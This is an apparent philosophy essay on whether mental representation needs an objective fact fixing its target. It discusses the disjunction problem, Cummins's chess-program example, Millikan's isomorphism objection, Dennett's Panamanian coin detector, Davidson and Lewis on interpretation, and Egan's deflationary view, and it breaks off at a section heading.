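# Whether mental content requires an objective fact about what a system is representing

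## The question and the terms it needs

A mental representation is a state of a mind or brain that is about something, such as a belief about the weather or a memory of a face. Such states can be right or wrong. For example, someone walking home at night might see a cow behind a hedge and take it for a horse. For her to be wrong, there must be something her state was supposed to get right, and philosophers of mind disagree about what determines this. Her own ways of telling whether she is right may determine it, or it may depend on a further fact about how creatures like her evolved, how she learned or, for a machine, what people built it to do.

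When the walker makes her mistake, some pattern of neural firing in her visual system does the representing. That physical state is the vehicle. Its content is the condition under which it is correct, which here is that a horse is standing behind the hedge. Its target is what it is supposed to represent on this occasion, whether or not it succeeds. Here the target is whatever animal is behind the hedge. Misrepresentation is a mismatch between content and target. The term "target" comes from the philosopher Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, who argues that error is possible only because content and target can vary independently. If either one fixed the other, the two would always match.

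The mistake requires a target as well as a horse-thought and a cow, though the target is easy to overlook. If the walker passes the same cow while daydreaming about a horse she rode as a child, she makes no mistake, even if the cow set off the daydream, because she is not applying the thought to the cow. Boghossian uses a similar case in *Naturalizing Content*, a critique of attempts to define meaning in terms of causes, where musing about horses leads someone to muse about cows without any error.

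The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* separates the question of what gives a state its target from the question of what gives it its content, and notes that the theories it surveys mostly address content. But the two questions are hard to keep apart. Many philosophers think genuine representation requires a capacity for misrepresentation, so it is doubtful that a state with no target represents anything. Many theories also derive a state's content from its function. If a state means whatever it is supposed to register, then its content is unsettled whenever its function is. Cummins would resist that last inference because he separates content from target. On his view, a state could keep its content even if nothing settled what it is applied to, though it could not then be wrong about anything.

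### The disjunction problem

The simplest account of content is causal. In the version that Boghossian starts from, a mental symbol expresses a property if it is a law that things with that property cause the symbol to occur. Horses trigger the walker's state, but so do cows on dark nights, so on this account the state means "horse or cow at night" rather than "horse". Since the animal behind the hedge is a cow at night, the account implies that the walker was right.

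Every error offered as a counterexample can be redescribed in the same way, so the theory leaves no room for error. This is the disjunction problem, named after the "this or that" contents the theory assigns. Altschul (2015) traces its modern form to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

A defender might object that cows do not reliably cause the state, since on most nights the walker can tell them from horses. *Covariance II*, a chapter of Cummins's earlier book *Meaning and Mental Representation*, replies that any causal route is reliable if the conditions are described in enough detail. In exactly that light, at that distance, with that hedge in the way, the cow will produce the horse-state every time. Some errors are also systematic. A person who always takes shrews for mice is still mistaken each time. Counting only what would trigger the state under ideal conditions does not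 help much either, because the natural way to define those conditions, as the ones in which the person would get it right, uses the notion the theory was meant to explain.

Fodor's own solution is that a symbol represents the cause on which its other causes depend. Shrews cause mouse-thoughts only because mice do and the two animals look alike, but mice would still cause mouse-thoughts in someone who had learned to tell them from shrews, so the dependence runs one way. Cummins tests the proposal by asking how each link might break. If mousy looks stopped producing mouse-thoughts, neither animal would cause them. If a disfiguring disease stopped mice from looking mousy, shrews would still cause them. The one-way dependence therefore appears only if one imagines the mouse link breaking at one place and the shrew link at another. Cummins finds this too contrived to explain anything, though he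 admits that he has no knock-down argument against it.

He also has a story that bears more directly on targets. A tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that a girl called Broomhilda has never seen one, so the adults train her to catch them by having her practise on shrews. Her state would not be linked to mice if she had not practised on shrews, and she would not have practised on shrews if the aim were not to catch a mouse. Because each link depends on the other, Fodor's test gives her state the content "shrew or mouse". Cummins thinks that it plainly means "mouse". If he is right, something other than the pattern of causes must give the state its content. That could be the adults' purpose in training her, but it could equally be something in Broomhilda, who knows that mice work in the potion and shrews do not.

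Neuroscientists face this problem too. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine that electrical outlets, which can look like faces, produce the same activity in a face-sensitive region of the brain as real faces do. If representing is just carrying information, that activity represents "face or outlet" and is correct in both cases. More information would not help, since a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach to the wrong side of an object, even though her visual states carry as much information as anyone else's. An assumption about the task makes error possible. If the region's task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. But the task comes from the researcher's hypothesis, and Baker and colleagues concede that this kind of analysis cannot determine which task is the right one.

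A theory that says a state is supposed to do something must also explain why it is supposed to do that and not something slightly different. Boghossian objects that facts about biological function become indeterminate exactly where the disjunction problem arises, and Altschul likewise considers the problem serious for both causal theories and theories based on function.

### Three claims that are hard to hold together

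The walker can discover her mistake without a biologist. She goes up to the hedge, sees horns, and gives up the belief. A system's standard is whatever in it sorts its own states or actions into right and wrong in this way. In a simpler system, the standard might be an error signal that adjusts a setting. It is natural to think that a system's standard also determines its targets. On this view, the walker was trying to get right whatever she would check her belief against.

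A sufficiently good model of a horse would also pass a closer look. Her checking therefore fits at least two candidates for what her state is supposed to register: horses, and things that look like horses from close up. She could add further tests, such as touching the animal or sending a blood sample to a vet, but her checking would still fit both horses and whatever can pass all the tests. A target is determinate when something settles it in favour of one candidate over its rivals, and nothing described so far does that.

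The puzzle can be put as three claims:

1. A state is wrong only by missing a target.
2. The system's own standards set the target.
3. Any such standard fits more than one target.

This argument is a reconstruction that draws on separate debates. Cummins holds that error means missing a target. The claim that standards set targets will appeal to anyone who thinks that something counts as a system's error only if the system can detect it. The claim that standards fit several targets extends the disjunction problem from the causes of a state to the checks that a system runs on it. This last claim is the boldest of the three because it covers every standard, and the example of one walker with one way of checking is not enough to prove it.

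The three claims are consistent. Together they imply that a state has several candidate targets and that no fact determines which of them it represents. There is still a fact about error when an object fits all of the candidates or none of them. The walker is wrong about the cow, for example, because it is neither a horse nor a thing that looks like one from close up. The model horse is the hard case because it fits one candidate but not the other. A contradiction follows only if one adds, as most people readily would, that a person who takes the model for a horse is simply wrong.

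### Two senses of "objective"

The question of whether content requires an objective fact about the target depends on which of two senses of "objective" is meant. In the weaker sense, an objective fact does not consist in what the system counts as correct. In the stronger sense, it does not depend on any mind at all. A designer's intention is objective only in the weaker sense. For example, the function of a laptop's trackpad is to move the cursor because its designers meant it to do that. Nothing in the laptop determines this function, but the function would not exist without designers or users. Philosophers could use "target-fixing fact" in either sense, but the weaker one is more useful. In that sense, a target-fixing fact settles a target and does not consist in what the system, or someone interpreting it, counts as correct.

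The stronger sense matters because some content is borrowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that a person's words and drawings have content because she uses them to convey what is in her mind. Content is original when it does not derive from any other content in this way. A road sign can borrow its content from the people who put it up, but if every mind borrowed its content from another mind, that content would have no original source. A theory of original content therefore cannot rest on functions that depend on the intentions of designers or users, as the encyclopedia's entry on teleological theories points out.

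The usual candidate is the etiological function, the effect for which a part was selected or kept in the past. An early formula by the philosopher Larry Wright, from 1976, gives X the function Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This is too broad. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through, yet nobody thinks the grip is for that. Wright conceded the case, and most later accounts require a process of selection. Selection also explains how a part can malfunction. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because natural selection favoured ancestral glands for doing so. Some philosophers also count learning or conditioning as selection.

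The contrast between standards and objective facts is complicated by the possibility that which standard a system has is itself an objective fact. An error signal in a brain exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, goes further and argues that the norms of function and representation emerge from physical processes, with a basis in thermodynamics. If he is right, someone can think that standards settle targets without making targets a matter of opinion. She denies only that anything beyond the standard is needed to settle them.

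### The possible answers

One answer is that an independent fact, not the system's own standards, must set its targets. On theories of selected function, this fact lies in an animal's evolutionary past, and Cummins's example of a chess program suggests that design can provide it for a machine. Either way, the fact has to determine the target more precisely than the causes did. If a history of selection fits "horse" and "horse-like thing" equally well, it doesn't determine which one is the target, which is the point of Boghossian's complaint about soft functions.

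Another answer is that the system's standards suffice, because some standards do narrow the candidates to one target. Defenders of this answer need to give an example of such standards. They can also say that a candidate need not be excluded if no possible check could distinguish it from a horse. But then the walker's belief, which seemed to be about an animal, risks becoming a belief about what she would find if she investigated.

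One can also hold that a state needs no single settled target. We can then keep all three claims if we drop the assumption that the person fooled by the model must be simply wrong. One way to reach this answer is interpretivism, the view that a system has the content that the best interpretation assigns to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that when two substantially different interpretations explain someone equally well, there is no fact of the matter about what that person believes. He still thinks the patterns in behaviour that support an interpretation are real, so not every interpretation is acceptable.

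Indeterminacy realism instead accepts that some representations have no single determinate content. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports that David Papineau once held such a view about creatures without beliefs and desires, but later gave it up. Bergman defended one in 2021 for the state that makes a frog snap at prey, comparing its indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness. Bergman also thinks there are good reasons to suppose that the indeterminacy does not extend to human beliefs, and the view is much easier to accept with that limit. Perhaps nothing settles whether a frog represents flies or small dark moving things, but it is harder to believe the same of the walker, who can say how a horse differs from a model of one.

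## Targets set by design in a chess program

A chess program is a convenient first case because anyone can inspect how it works, and it doesn't matter whether it has a mind. Cummins introduces his theory of error with a program playing an endgame. The program's mistake is easy to locate, and it is fairly clear what the program was supposed to represent.

### The rejected move

The program stores a board position as a matrix with one cell for each square. For example, POS(1,7) = k records that the black king is on the seventh square of the first row. In the current position, P1, the black king faces a white king, bishop and knight. The program plays White and must avoid stalemate, a draw that occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move.

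A subroutine called LOOK-AHEAD predicts that the black king will move into the corner. White's pieces would then cover every square around it, so LOOK-AHEAD tests moving the white king back to free a square, and predicts that the black king will move there. These three moves form a series, M. To evaluate M, LOOK-AHEAD needs a matrix that represents P2, the position after M. But the matrix it builds represents a different position, P3, which is a stalemate. LOOK-AHEAD therefore evaluates M as leading to stalemate, and the program rejects the white king's move.

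The matrix accurately represents P3. If a game reached P3, the program could use the same matrix to record the current position without error. The matrix is wrong here only because the program was supposed to represent P2. For Cummins, therefore, producing a representation is an error when its target on that occasion does not satisfy its content. The matrix's content is that the pieces stand as they do in P3, and P2 does not satisfy that content.

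The example supports his argument that content and target must be independent. If the matrix's content determined its target, the target would be P3 and the matrix would be correct. The matrix would also be correct if its target determined its content, because it would then represent P2 whatever was in its cells.

A representation cannot specify its own target. Cummins considers a mental representation with the content "The Eiffel Tower is my target". Someone who reads those words will produce such a representation in understanding them, but its target will be the meaning of the sentence, not the Eiffel Tower.

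Error is also different from falsehood. In one of Cummins's examples, a student learns that people recognise letters more easily within words than alone, and that the same holds for pronounceable non-words. She remembers only the part about words. When a multiple-choice exam asks which statement best describes the effect, she picks the narrower one and gets the question wrong, although her answer is true. A person can also represent something false without error, as when she supposes that a claim is true in order to refute it. So to identify an error, we need to know what a representation was supposed to represent, not just whether it is true.

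### How a variable gets its target

Cummins calls a mechanism an "intender" if its function is to represent a certain thing. An intender need not have conscious intentions. His simplest example is a variable in a chess program, CURRENT_POSITION. The programmer wrote the rest of the program on the assumption that this variable gives the current position, so storing a matrix there aims it at the current position, whatever the matrix represents. If the program stores the wrong matrix, it will choose its moves as if the pieces were somewhere else.

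The same representation can be correct in one mechanism and an error in another. For example, one of Pavlov's dogs has learned to expect food when a bell rings, so it represents food when it hears one. Cummins says this is not an error if the mechanism's function is to represent what is coming next. It would be an error if its function were to represent the current sound.

A programmer does not have to think of each target in advance. The program might have a variable for the position after M, where M is itself a variable that can hold any series of moves. The design sets the first variable's general job, but once the program has filled in M, the starting position and the rules of chess determine that the target is P2. This nesting, as Cummins calls it, allows a system with a limited number of intenders to have an unlimited number of targets.

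Cummins argues that the target depends on what the design assumes the variable will contain, not on what the program would need to represent in order to succeed, because a program can benefit from a mistake. Suppose the king move was bad for some reason LOOK-AHEAD had not considered. Then building the wrong matrix helped the program, but the program still misrepresented the position after M. We could not say that it did if its target were whatever would have helped.

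The program cannot detect its mistake. Its test for stalemate gives the right result for the matrix it receives, and nothing compares that matrix with P2. If the program is still in error, its own standards did not set the target, so the example counts against the claim that a system's standards always set its targets. Someone who thinks a system can make only errors it can detect could reply that the mistake is the programmer's, not the program's.

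### What makes a function the function it is

Cummins explains targets in terms of functions, so he needs to say what gives an intender its function. He thinks existing theories of function are unsuitable for two reasons. They assign functions to types of thing, but two matrices of the same type can have different targets on different occasions. They also tie having a function too closely to performing it successfully. *Structural Semantics* (Johnson 2002), a dissertation that defends a theory close to Cummins's, quotes at length from the chapter in which he tries to explain where an intender's function comes from.

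Cummins deals with the difficulty about types by assigning functions to the mechanisms that produce representations. A matrix then inherits its target from the mechanism that produced it. The difficulty about success is harder, since a mechanism can be useful without being accurate. For example, a field mouse loses less by mistaking a crow for a hawk than by mistaking a hawk for a crow. Because crows are much more common than hawks, a fast system that raises many false alarms may serve the mouse better than a slower one that makes fewer mistakes. Cummins therefore wants to allow that a mechanism can have the function of representing something even if neither it nor its ancestors ever represented that thing accurately.

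His proposal, as Johnson reports it, is that a mechanism has the function of representing something if what the mechanism contributes to the larger system depends on how well its representations fit that thing. Suppose a traveller uses a perfectly accurate map of one city to get around a slightly different one. To explain where she goes wrong, we have to compare the map with the city she is in, so that city is the target, even though the map fits the other city better. In the same way, we explain the chess program's successes and failures by comparing its matrix with the position that M would actually produce.

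This proposal does not mention a designer or any history of selection. It fits a view that *Functional Analysis and Etiology* attributes to Cummins's earlier work, that we explain why a structure exists by citing the causes that produced it, not its function. However, in a review of his book, the philosopher Ruth Millikan reads him as relying on a naturalistic theory of purpose, such as her own, which is based on natural selection. The two interpretations agree about an ordinary chess program, but they can differ about one that was neither designed nor selected.

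### Content as structural match

Cummins also needs an account of content that does not depend on what a representation is used for, and he models it on maps. According to *Understanding Structural Representations* (Artiga 2024), the reasoning behind this approach is that maps are clear examples of representations, so a mental mechanism used in an analogous way should count as a representation too.

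On Cummins's theory, a structure represents whatever it is isomorphic to. Johnson quotes his definition. Two structures are isomorphic if there is a way of pairing them up that meets these conditions:

1. Each object in the represented structure corresponds to exactly one object in the representing structure.
2. Each relation in the represented structure corresponds to exactly one relation in the representing structure.
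3. Whenever a relation holds between objects in the represented structure, the corresponding relation holds between the corresponding objects in the other.

Parts of a structure can represent too, but only because the whole structure has a match.

Cummins's own illustration is a mechanical car, the Autobot, which finds its way through a maze using a card with a jagged slit in it. As the car moves, its wheels pull the card along, and a pin in the slit controls the steering. Each bend in the slit corresponds to a turn in the maze. If someone puts the card in upside down, the car turns left where it should turn right. But the slit still has the same structure as the maze, because left bends now correspond to right turns and right bends to left turns.

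Cummins accepts that the card represents the maze either way up. He compares an upside-down card to a map held the wrong way round, which contains the right information even though the person using it will get lost. He also accepts that a representation never has just one content, because any structure is isomorphic to many things. Johnson explains that Cummins regards this as harmless because a correct representation has its target among the things it represents. On this view, only the target has to be determinate.

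Millikan objects in her *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* that this makes it too easy for a representation to be correct. Whether two physical things are isomorphic depends on which of their parts and relations we count. We can divide a sheet of paper with ink on it into parts in indefinitely many ways, and indefinitely many relations hold between those parts. Someone also has to specify which parts of a map go with which parts of Chicago. She calls this a projection rule, and without one there is no definite answer to whether the map matches the city.

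The chess program has the same problem. Under the usual rule, POS(1,7) stands for the seventh square of the first row, and the matrix that LOOK-AHEAD builds represents P3. But if we paired the cells with different squares, the same matrix could represent P2, and the program would have made no mistake. Millikan asks what makes a structure a correct representation of the current chess position, given that it could represent any position under a suitable rule.

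This is damaging because Cummins designed his theory to allow for error. If the matrix represents everything it matches under some rule, its target will nearly always be among those things, however precisely the design specifies the target, so the matrix will almost never misrepresent it. This resembles the disjunction problem, except that content expands to include whatever the structure can be made to fit.

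Cummins could try to limit the rules by counting only genuine relations, such as distance, and not artificial ones. *Isomorphism in mind*, a dissertation on isomorphism in theories of perception and representation, argues that realism about properties is not a sufficient constraint. Chess illustrates why it might not be. Reflecting a position from left to right preserves the distances between the pieces but may put the black king on the other side of the board. A matrix that matched a position only in these distances would fit its mirror image equally well.

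Millikan herself holds that the projection rule comes from the part of the system that uses the representation, which she calls the consumer. Natural selection or learning has designed the consumer to read representations in a particular way. For the chess program, the corresponding fact would be that its designer built the stalemate test to treat each cell as standing for a particular square. This rules out the alternative pairings, so the matrix represents P3 and not P2.

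Millikan also thinks that Cummins looks for structure in the wrong place. When a honeybee dances to show other bees where nectar is, rotating the dance by 20 degrees changes the direction it indicates by 20 degrees. The important structure is in the relations between possible dances, so an individual dance can be quite simple. She suspects that mental representations could be like this, in which case we could understand them only as part of a scheme that a system is designed to use.

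Cummins responded to her in *Reply to Millikan* (2000), published in the same journal issue. The theory in his book already gives him one reason to reject her solution. According to the abstract of *The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* (2008), he argues that theories which define content by use make scientific explanations vacuous. For example, if representing a stalemate just means causing the program to reject a move, then saying that its matrix represented a stalemate doesn't explain why the program rejected the move. The abstract says he is right that a theory should avoid this result, but that a different objection is fatal to his own theory.

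The charge of vacuity seems weaker against Millikan than against someone who defines content by actual use, because she appeals to how the consumer is designed to read the matrix, and a faulty consumer might read it differently. Her solution also allows content and target to differ. The design can include both a rule for reading any matrix and a specification of which position this matrix is supposed to represent. The rule then gives P3 as the matrix's content, and the specification gives P2 as its target. Cummins's argument about error shows that content and target must be able to differ, but not that they must have separate sources.

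Under Millikan's solution, design has to fix content as well as the target. Shea (2010), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues that isomorphisms are too easy to find and that purpose alone fixes content in her theory. If he is right, structural match cannot give the chess program content independent of its design.

### If there were no programmer

In the ordinary case, P2 is the target because a programmer wrote LOOK-AHEAD to work out the position after a series of moves. This is a deployment function, which a part of an artefact has because it contributes to the purpose for which people design, deploy or use the whole. The function depends on the programmer's mind, so it is an objective fact only in the weaker sense and cannot be a source of original content. Preston notes in *The Case of the Recalcitrant Prototype* that people commonly regard human intentions as necessary for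 an artefact to have a function, though it is hard to show that any particular person's intentions are necessary.

Suppose instead that a freak series of copying errors produced the same program, and nobody has ever used it. It would build the same matrix and reject the same move. It might contain a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, but nobody would have chosen that name to record what the variable was for. It is not obvious that this program would be making a mistake.

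Johnson illustrates the difficulty with a program she wrote to average five grades. A faulty loop ran once too often, so the program divided by six. For the grades 67, 98, 87, 56 and 71, it gave about 63.2 instead of 75.8. If "function" means the operation the program carries out, its function was to divide the total by six, and 63.2 was the right result. The result is an error only if "function" means purpose, and the obvious source of that purpose is Johnson's intention to average five grades. She therefore objects that Cummins conflates a system's architecture, which we can describe without mentioning purposes, with its design, which seems to require them.

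Cummins's proposal about contributions to a larger system might help, since we can ask what a part contributes without knowing where it came from. The fit between the matrix and P2 helps explain how well the program plays chess, which suggests that P2 is the target even without a programmer. But this assumes that playing chess well is the capacity we should explain. If we wanted to explain why the program makes exactly the moves it does, including the bad ones, the matrix of P3 would contribute just what it should. Johnson raises a related worry that Cummins still relies on a notion of what benefits the system without explaining it in naturalistic terms. For an animal, we can at least point to survival, but a program that nobody made or uses has nothing comparable at stake.

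The answer may depend on how the mistake came about. If an electrical fault altered the matrix once, we could compare that occasion with the many others when the same routine correctly worked out the position after a series of moves. Those correct results would be some reason to say that the routine's target was P2, even if nobody wrote the routine. If the fault is in the code, however, the program will build the same matrix every time it considers M from P1. We could then say equally truly that it is playing chess with a bug or playing a slightly different game correctly. If a programmer had meant it to play chess, that intention would settle which description was right, but this program had no programmer.

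## Targets set by use and interpretation in a coin detector

The users of an artefact, as well as its programmer, can give it a target, and they can change that target without altering the mechanism. Dennett's example, from a 1987 essay, is the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. A US quarter normally puts the detector into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. However, the detector rejects some genuine quarters, and some slugs (worthless metal discs) also put it into state Q.

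### The same state in two countries

An engineer who knew the mechanism well could describe a kind of slug that puts the detector into Q as reliably as a quarter does. So the laws of physics give us no reason to say that it detects quarters rather than "quarters or slugs of that kind". This is the disjunction problem again, but Dennett thinks it is easy to solve for the machine. Its designers, owners and users all want it to pick out quarters, so accepting a slug is an error. If such slugs became common, the owners would probably pay for a more sensitive detector, but until then it is cheaper to put up with a few mistakes.

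Now suppose that someone moves the detector to Panama and installs it in a machine that takes quarter-balboas. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. People can easily tell the two coins apart by their designs, but standard vending machines cannot, because the coins have the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition. The detector goes into the same physical state for either coin, but different acceptances now count as errors:

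| Object accepted | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | correct | error |
| Quarter-balboa | error | correct |
| Slug | error | error |

The move changes nothing inside the detector, but it changes the detector's deployment function, because people now use it to collect a different coin. The detector's only standard is a physical test that all three objects pass in both countries, so the standard cannot set the target. The deployment function depends on people's purposes, not on what they count as correct on a particular occasion. If the Panamanian owner finds a US quarter in the cash box and takes it for a balboa, the machine has still made a mistake. Unlike Cummins, Dennett does not separate content from target. On Dennett's account, the state means whatever coin it is supposed to register, so the move changes both.

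It is less clear when the change happens. Suppose the detector has worked in the United States for ten years and now receives its first quarter-balboa in Panama. Dennett thinks the answer depends on how it got there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can pick out quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones become correct once somebody notices that the detector is useful and starts using it. A counter that still included all its American coins would make no difference. Physically, the detector could be just like one that the Panamanian government had ordered new.

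But Dennett does not treat anyone's intention as decisive, since the franchise holder may be a fool. A person who sincerely sets out to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is also a superb paperweight, and we can insist that it is really a watch only if we decide that makers' intentions always settle the matter. Dennett thinks we often do better to look at what a thing is good at. If he is right, the chess programmer's intention is only one of the facts an interpreter has to weigh in deciding what LOOK-AHEAD was supposed to represent.

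### Original and borrowed content

Dennett offered the vending machine to Fodor as a simple case of misrepresentation, and Fodor immediately replied that it was irrelevant. He agreed with John Searle that artefacts have only borrowed content. On this view, nothing in the detector really means "quarter", and moving it to Panama changes only which description of it is convenient. He held that thoughts, by contrast, have original content, and that there is always a fact about what they mean.

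Dennett tests the contrast on a man called Jones, who has seen horses all his life. Someone takes Jones to a planet of "schmorses", which only a trained biologist with special equipment can tell from horses, and shows him one. Believers in original content say there is a fact about whether he mistakenly thinks he sees a horse, correctly thinks he sees a schmorse, or has neither belief because of the journey, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett says that Jones is in the same position as the detector in Panama. Only his history and purposes could favour one description, and they might not. It follows that a person has no special authority about what his own thoughts mean, since their meaning could change without any change inside him. Some of Dennett's opponents accept this consequence but still insist that there is a fact about what Jones believes.

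Dennett argues for treating Jones like the machine with a thought experiment. A woman who wants to live in the 25th century arranges to hibernate until 2401 in a capsule carried by a robot that will find energy and avoid danger. She will be unconscious, so the robot must make its own plans. It can bargain with other robots and report on its own states, and it may even take up projects that harm her. If artefacts have only borrowed content, all of the robot's apparent beliefs borrow their content from her purpose in building it. But Dennett, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, thinks we are related to our genes much as the robot is related to her. Natural selection built us as machines for preserving genes, though we can ignore that job and pursue aims of our own. He concludes that if the robot borrows its content, we borrow ours.

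This conclusion does not follow as directly as Dennett suggests. The robot could borrow content from the woman's thoughts about what it should do. But genes have no thoughts, and Dennett insists that natural selection does not represent anything, so content that comes from natural selection would be original. He more or less concedes this when he welcomes the fact that the chain of borrowing ends in a process that represents nothing. The real disagreement is about whether our content is determinate. The distinction between original and borrowed content does not settle that, because borrowed content can be precise, as on a road sign, and original content could still be vague.

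Dennett also argues that natural selection leaves content unsettled because no text records what each part was for. Many animals, from fish to humans, have circuits that respond to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that, before people built churches and bridges, the only things with this symmetry were other animals facing the viewer. So the circuit might represent symmetry, an animal facing the viewer, or a predator. It gives false alarms, but for a fish, as for the field mouse, the speed may be worth them. Dennett thinks that what the circuit does for the animal makes some of these descriptions better than others, but that nothing further decides between equally good ones.

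Dennett also gives a human case. A tribe uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes, and all the glug they have met is methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call that glug as well. Methane and gaseous hydrocarbons are both natural kinds, so chemistry does not determine which of them "glug" means, and neither does anything the tribe has said or done. Dennett says there is no fact about whether they are making a mistake. If they learn chemistry, they will have to choose between the two meanings, but their choice will not reveal what they meant all along.

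This is persuasive about glug, but the tribe has never needed to distinguish methane from other hydrocarbons, whereas the walker does distinguish horses from models of them. The glug case alone therefore doesn't show that her thought is as unsettled as theirs.

Those who think that content is determinate have to say what makes it so. The philosopher Fred Dretske appealed to learning. He thought the robot would have only borrowed content when first switched on, but that its states could acquire definite functions of their own as it learned from its surroundings. On his account, a state can misrepresent only after learning has ended, so he needs a line between the learning period and what comes after. Fodor objected that any such line is arbitrary. Dennett adds that if learning could give an individual's states definite functions, then natural selection could do the same for a species, and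 it would be just as hard to say when the meaning becomes fixed.

### How interpreters choose

If nothing deeper settles what Jones believes, interpretivists still need to say what makes one interpretation better than another. Donald Davidson and David Lewis gave the best-known answers in the 1970s. Both imagine an interpreter who has to work out from scratch what somebody believes, wants and means.

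Davidson's main constraint on interpretation is charity. The interpreter should read the person as mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, which leaves room for error only against a background of agreement. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. Your companion may have misjudged the mast's position, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for boats that you call ketches. Charity requires the interpreter to attribute either a false belief or an unusual use of the word, whichever makes better sense of him overall.

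Lewis supposes that we know all the physical facts about a man, Karl, and asks how they determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Under Lewis's version of charity, we should ascribe the beliefs and desires that Karl ought to have, given the life he has led. If Karl grew up surrounded by clever fakes, we should ascribe the false beliefs that his evidence supports. Lewis also requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. He later added a preference for interpretations that assign natural properties rather than contrived ones.

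These constraints can separate candidates that the causal theories could not. Suppose the walker carries a carrot to the model horse. This makes sense if she wants to feed a horse and thinks she has found one, but not if she thinks only that she has found something that looks like a horse. Her surprise when it fails to eat fits the same interpretation. The coin detector has no such plans or expectations. A belief about quarters, about balboas or about discs of a certain weight would fit its behaviour equally well. Davidson would not credit it with beliefs at all, because he thought only creatures with a language have them.

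Two interpretations may still be equally good. Davidson compares this to giving a temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where the numbers differ but record the same facts. This seems right in many cases, because a difference in the meanings we assign can offset a difference in the beliefs. The comparison is less reassuring when the question is about error. If one acceptable interpretation of the tribe makes their remark about acetylene false and another makes it true, then whether they were wrong depends on which interpretation we use, and people don't usually think of their mistakes that way.

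Lewis doubted that serious ties of this kind could occur. If someone showed him two very different interpretations of Karl that both fitted every constraint perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. This is more an expression of confidence than an argument, and he would still have to name the missing constraint in each case.

### Content as a gloss

Davidson and Lewis both think that the person's own life and behaviour determine which interpretation is best. The philosopher Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), gives a larger role to the explainer's interests. Her main example is the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of an early stage of vision. The mechanism he describes smooths the pattern of light on the retina and measures how the brightness changes from point to point. It computes ∇²(G ∗ I), where I is the brightness at each point, G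 is a bell-shaped smoothing function, ∗ is the smoothing operation, and ∇² adds up the second derivatives in the two directions across the image. Places where the result passes through zero correspond to sharp changes in brightness, which often mark the edges of objects.

Egan calls the numerical inputs and outputs of this function the mechanism's mathematical content. She thinks this content is essential to the mechanism, since a device that computed a different function would be a different device. She uses "cognitive content" for what we would ordinarily say the mechanism represents, such as the edge of a table, and argues that this content could have been different. If the same mechanism were connected to the ear, it would compute the same function, but its inputs would depend on sound, and nobody would say that its outputs represented edges. Egan thinks it quite plausible that each sense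 has a mechanism of this sort.

Someone who thinks that states have their contents essentially need not accept this. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that Egan assumes the states in the visual and auditory systems are of the same kind. If what a state is supposed to represent helps determine its kind, then moving the mechanism produces a different kind of state. Orlandi points out that an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on where and how people use it. Like the coin detector, it has a job in each setting, though no single job apart from its setting.

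Another of Egan's examples is closer to Dennett's. A mechanism called Visua helps creatures on Earth to see by responding to the edges of objects. Its physical duplicate on Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, helps creatures there to see by responding to shadows. A textbook on Earth describes the mechanism as representing edges. The publisher wants a new edition that will sell on both planets, so the author has to invent the word "edgedow" to cover both edges and shadows. Nothing in nature makes "edge" a better description than "edgedow", but sales on Earth fall because readers want to know how they see edges and now need an appendix to find out. For Egan, cognitive content is a gloss, an informal description that connects a theory with what its readers wanted to understand.

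Error is also part of the gloss. In poor light, a shadow may put the mechanism into the state that an edge would usually cause, and we then say that it mistook a shadow for an edge. Yet it has computed its function correctly, just as the coin detector's physical test works correctly on a slug. We call the result a mistake because we want to explain how an animal sees its surroundings, and this time the computation did not help it do so. Only a malfunction that made the mechanism compute the wrong value would be an error in its mathematical content. On this view, the target comes from the ability that the theorist wants to explain.

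Egan's most recent full statement of the view is her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, which she summarises in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. She denies that any special relation makes a state a representation of something, and holds that people always attribute content for practical purposes. She applies this to everyday talk as well as to neuroscience. As Orlandi explains, Egan compares ascribing a belief to measuring a temperature. We use a number to describe how warm a room is without supposing that there is a number in the room. Likewise, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a set of causes in that person without supposing that there is anything like the sentence in their head. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that this discards too much of our ordinary picture of ourselves. Egan replies, in her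 *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, that we do not have to choose between the ordinary picture and the scientific one.

Mathematical content is probably no more settled. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir points out that we can map the same physical states to different mathematical contents. For example, a circuit might output a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high voltage stands for 1, but "or" if high voltage stands for 0. Shagrir thinks more specific content determines which function a system computes, and if so, Egan has the order of explanation backwards. Egan, however, does not rely on mathematical content alone. In the summary of her book, she sees little point in asking whether a brain structure really represents a particular vector. She says the mathematical description is justified if it captures how the system's causes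 are organised, and both descriptions of the circuit seem to do that.

### Whether content still explains behaviour

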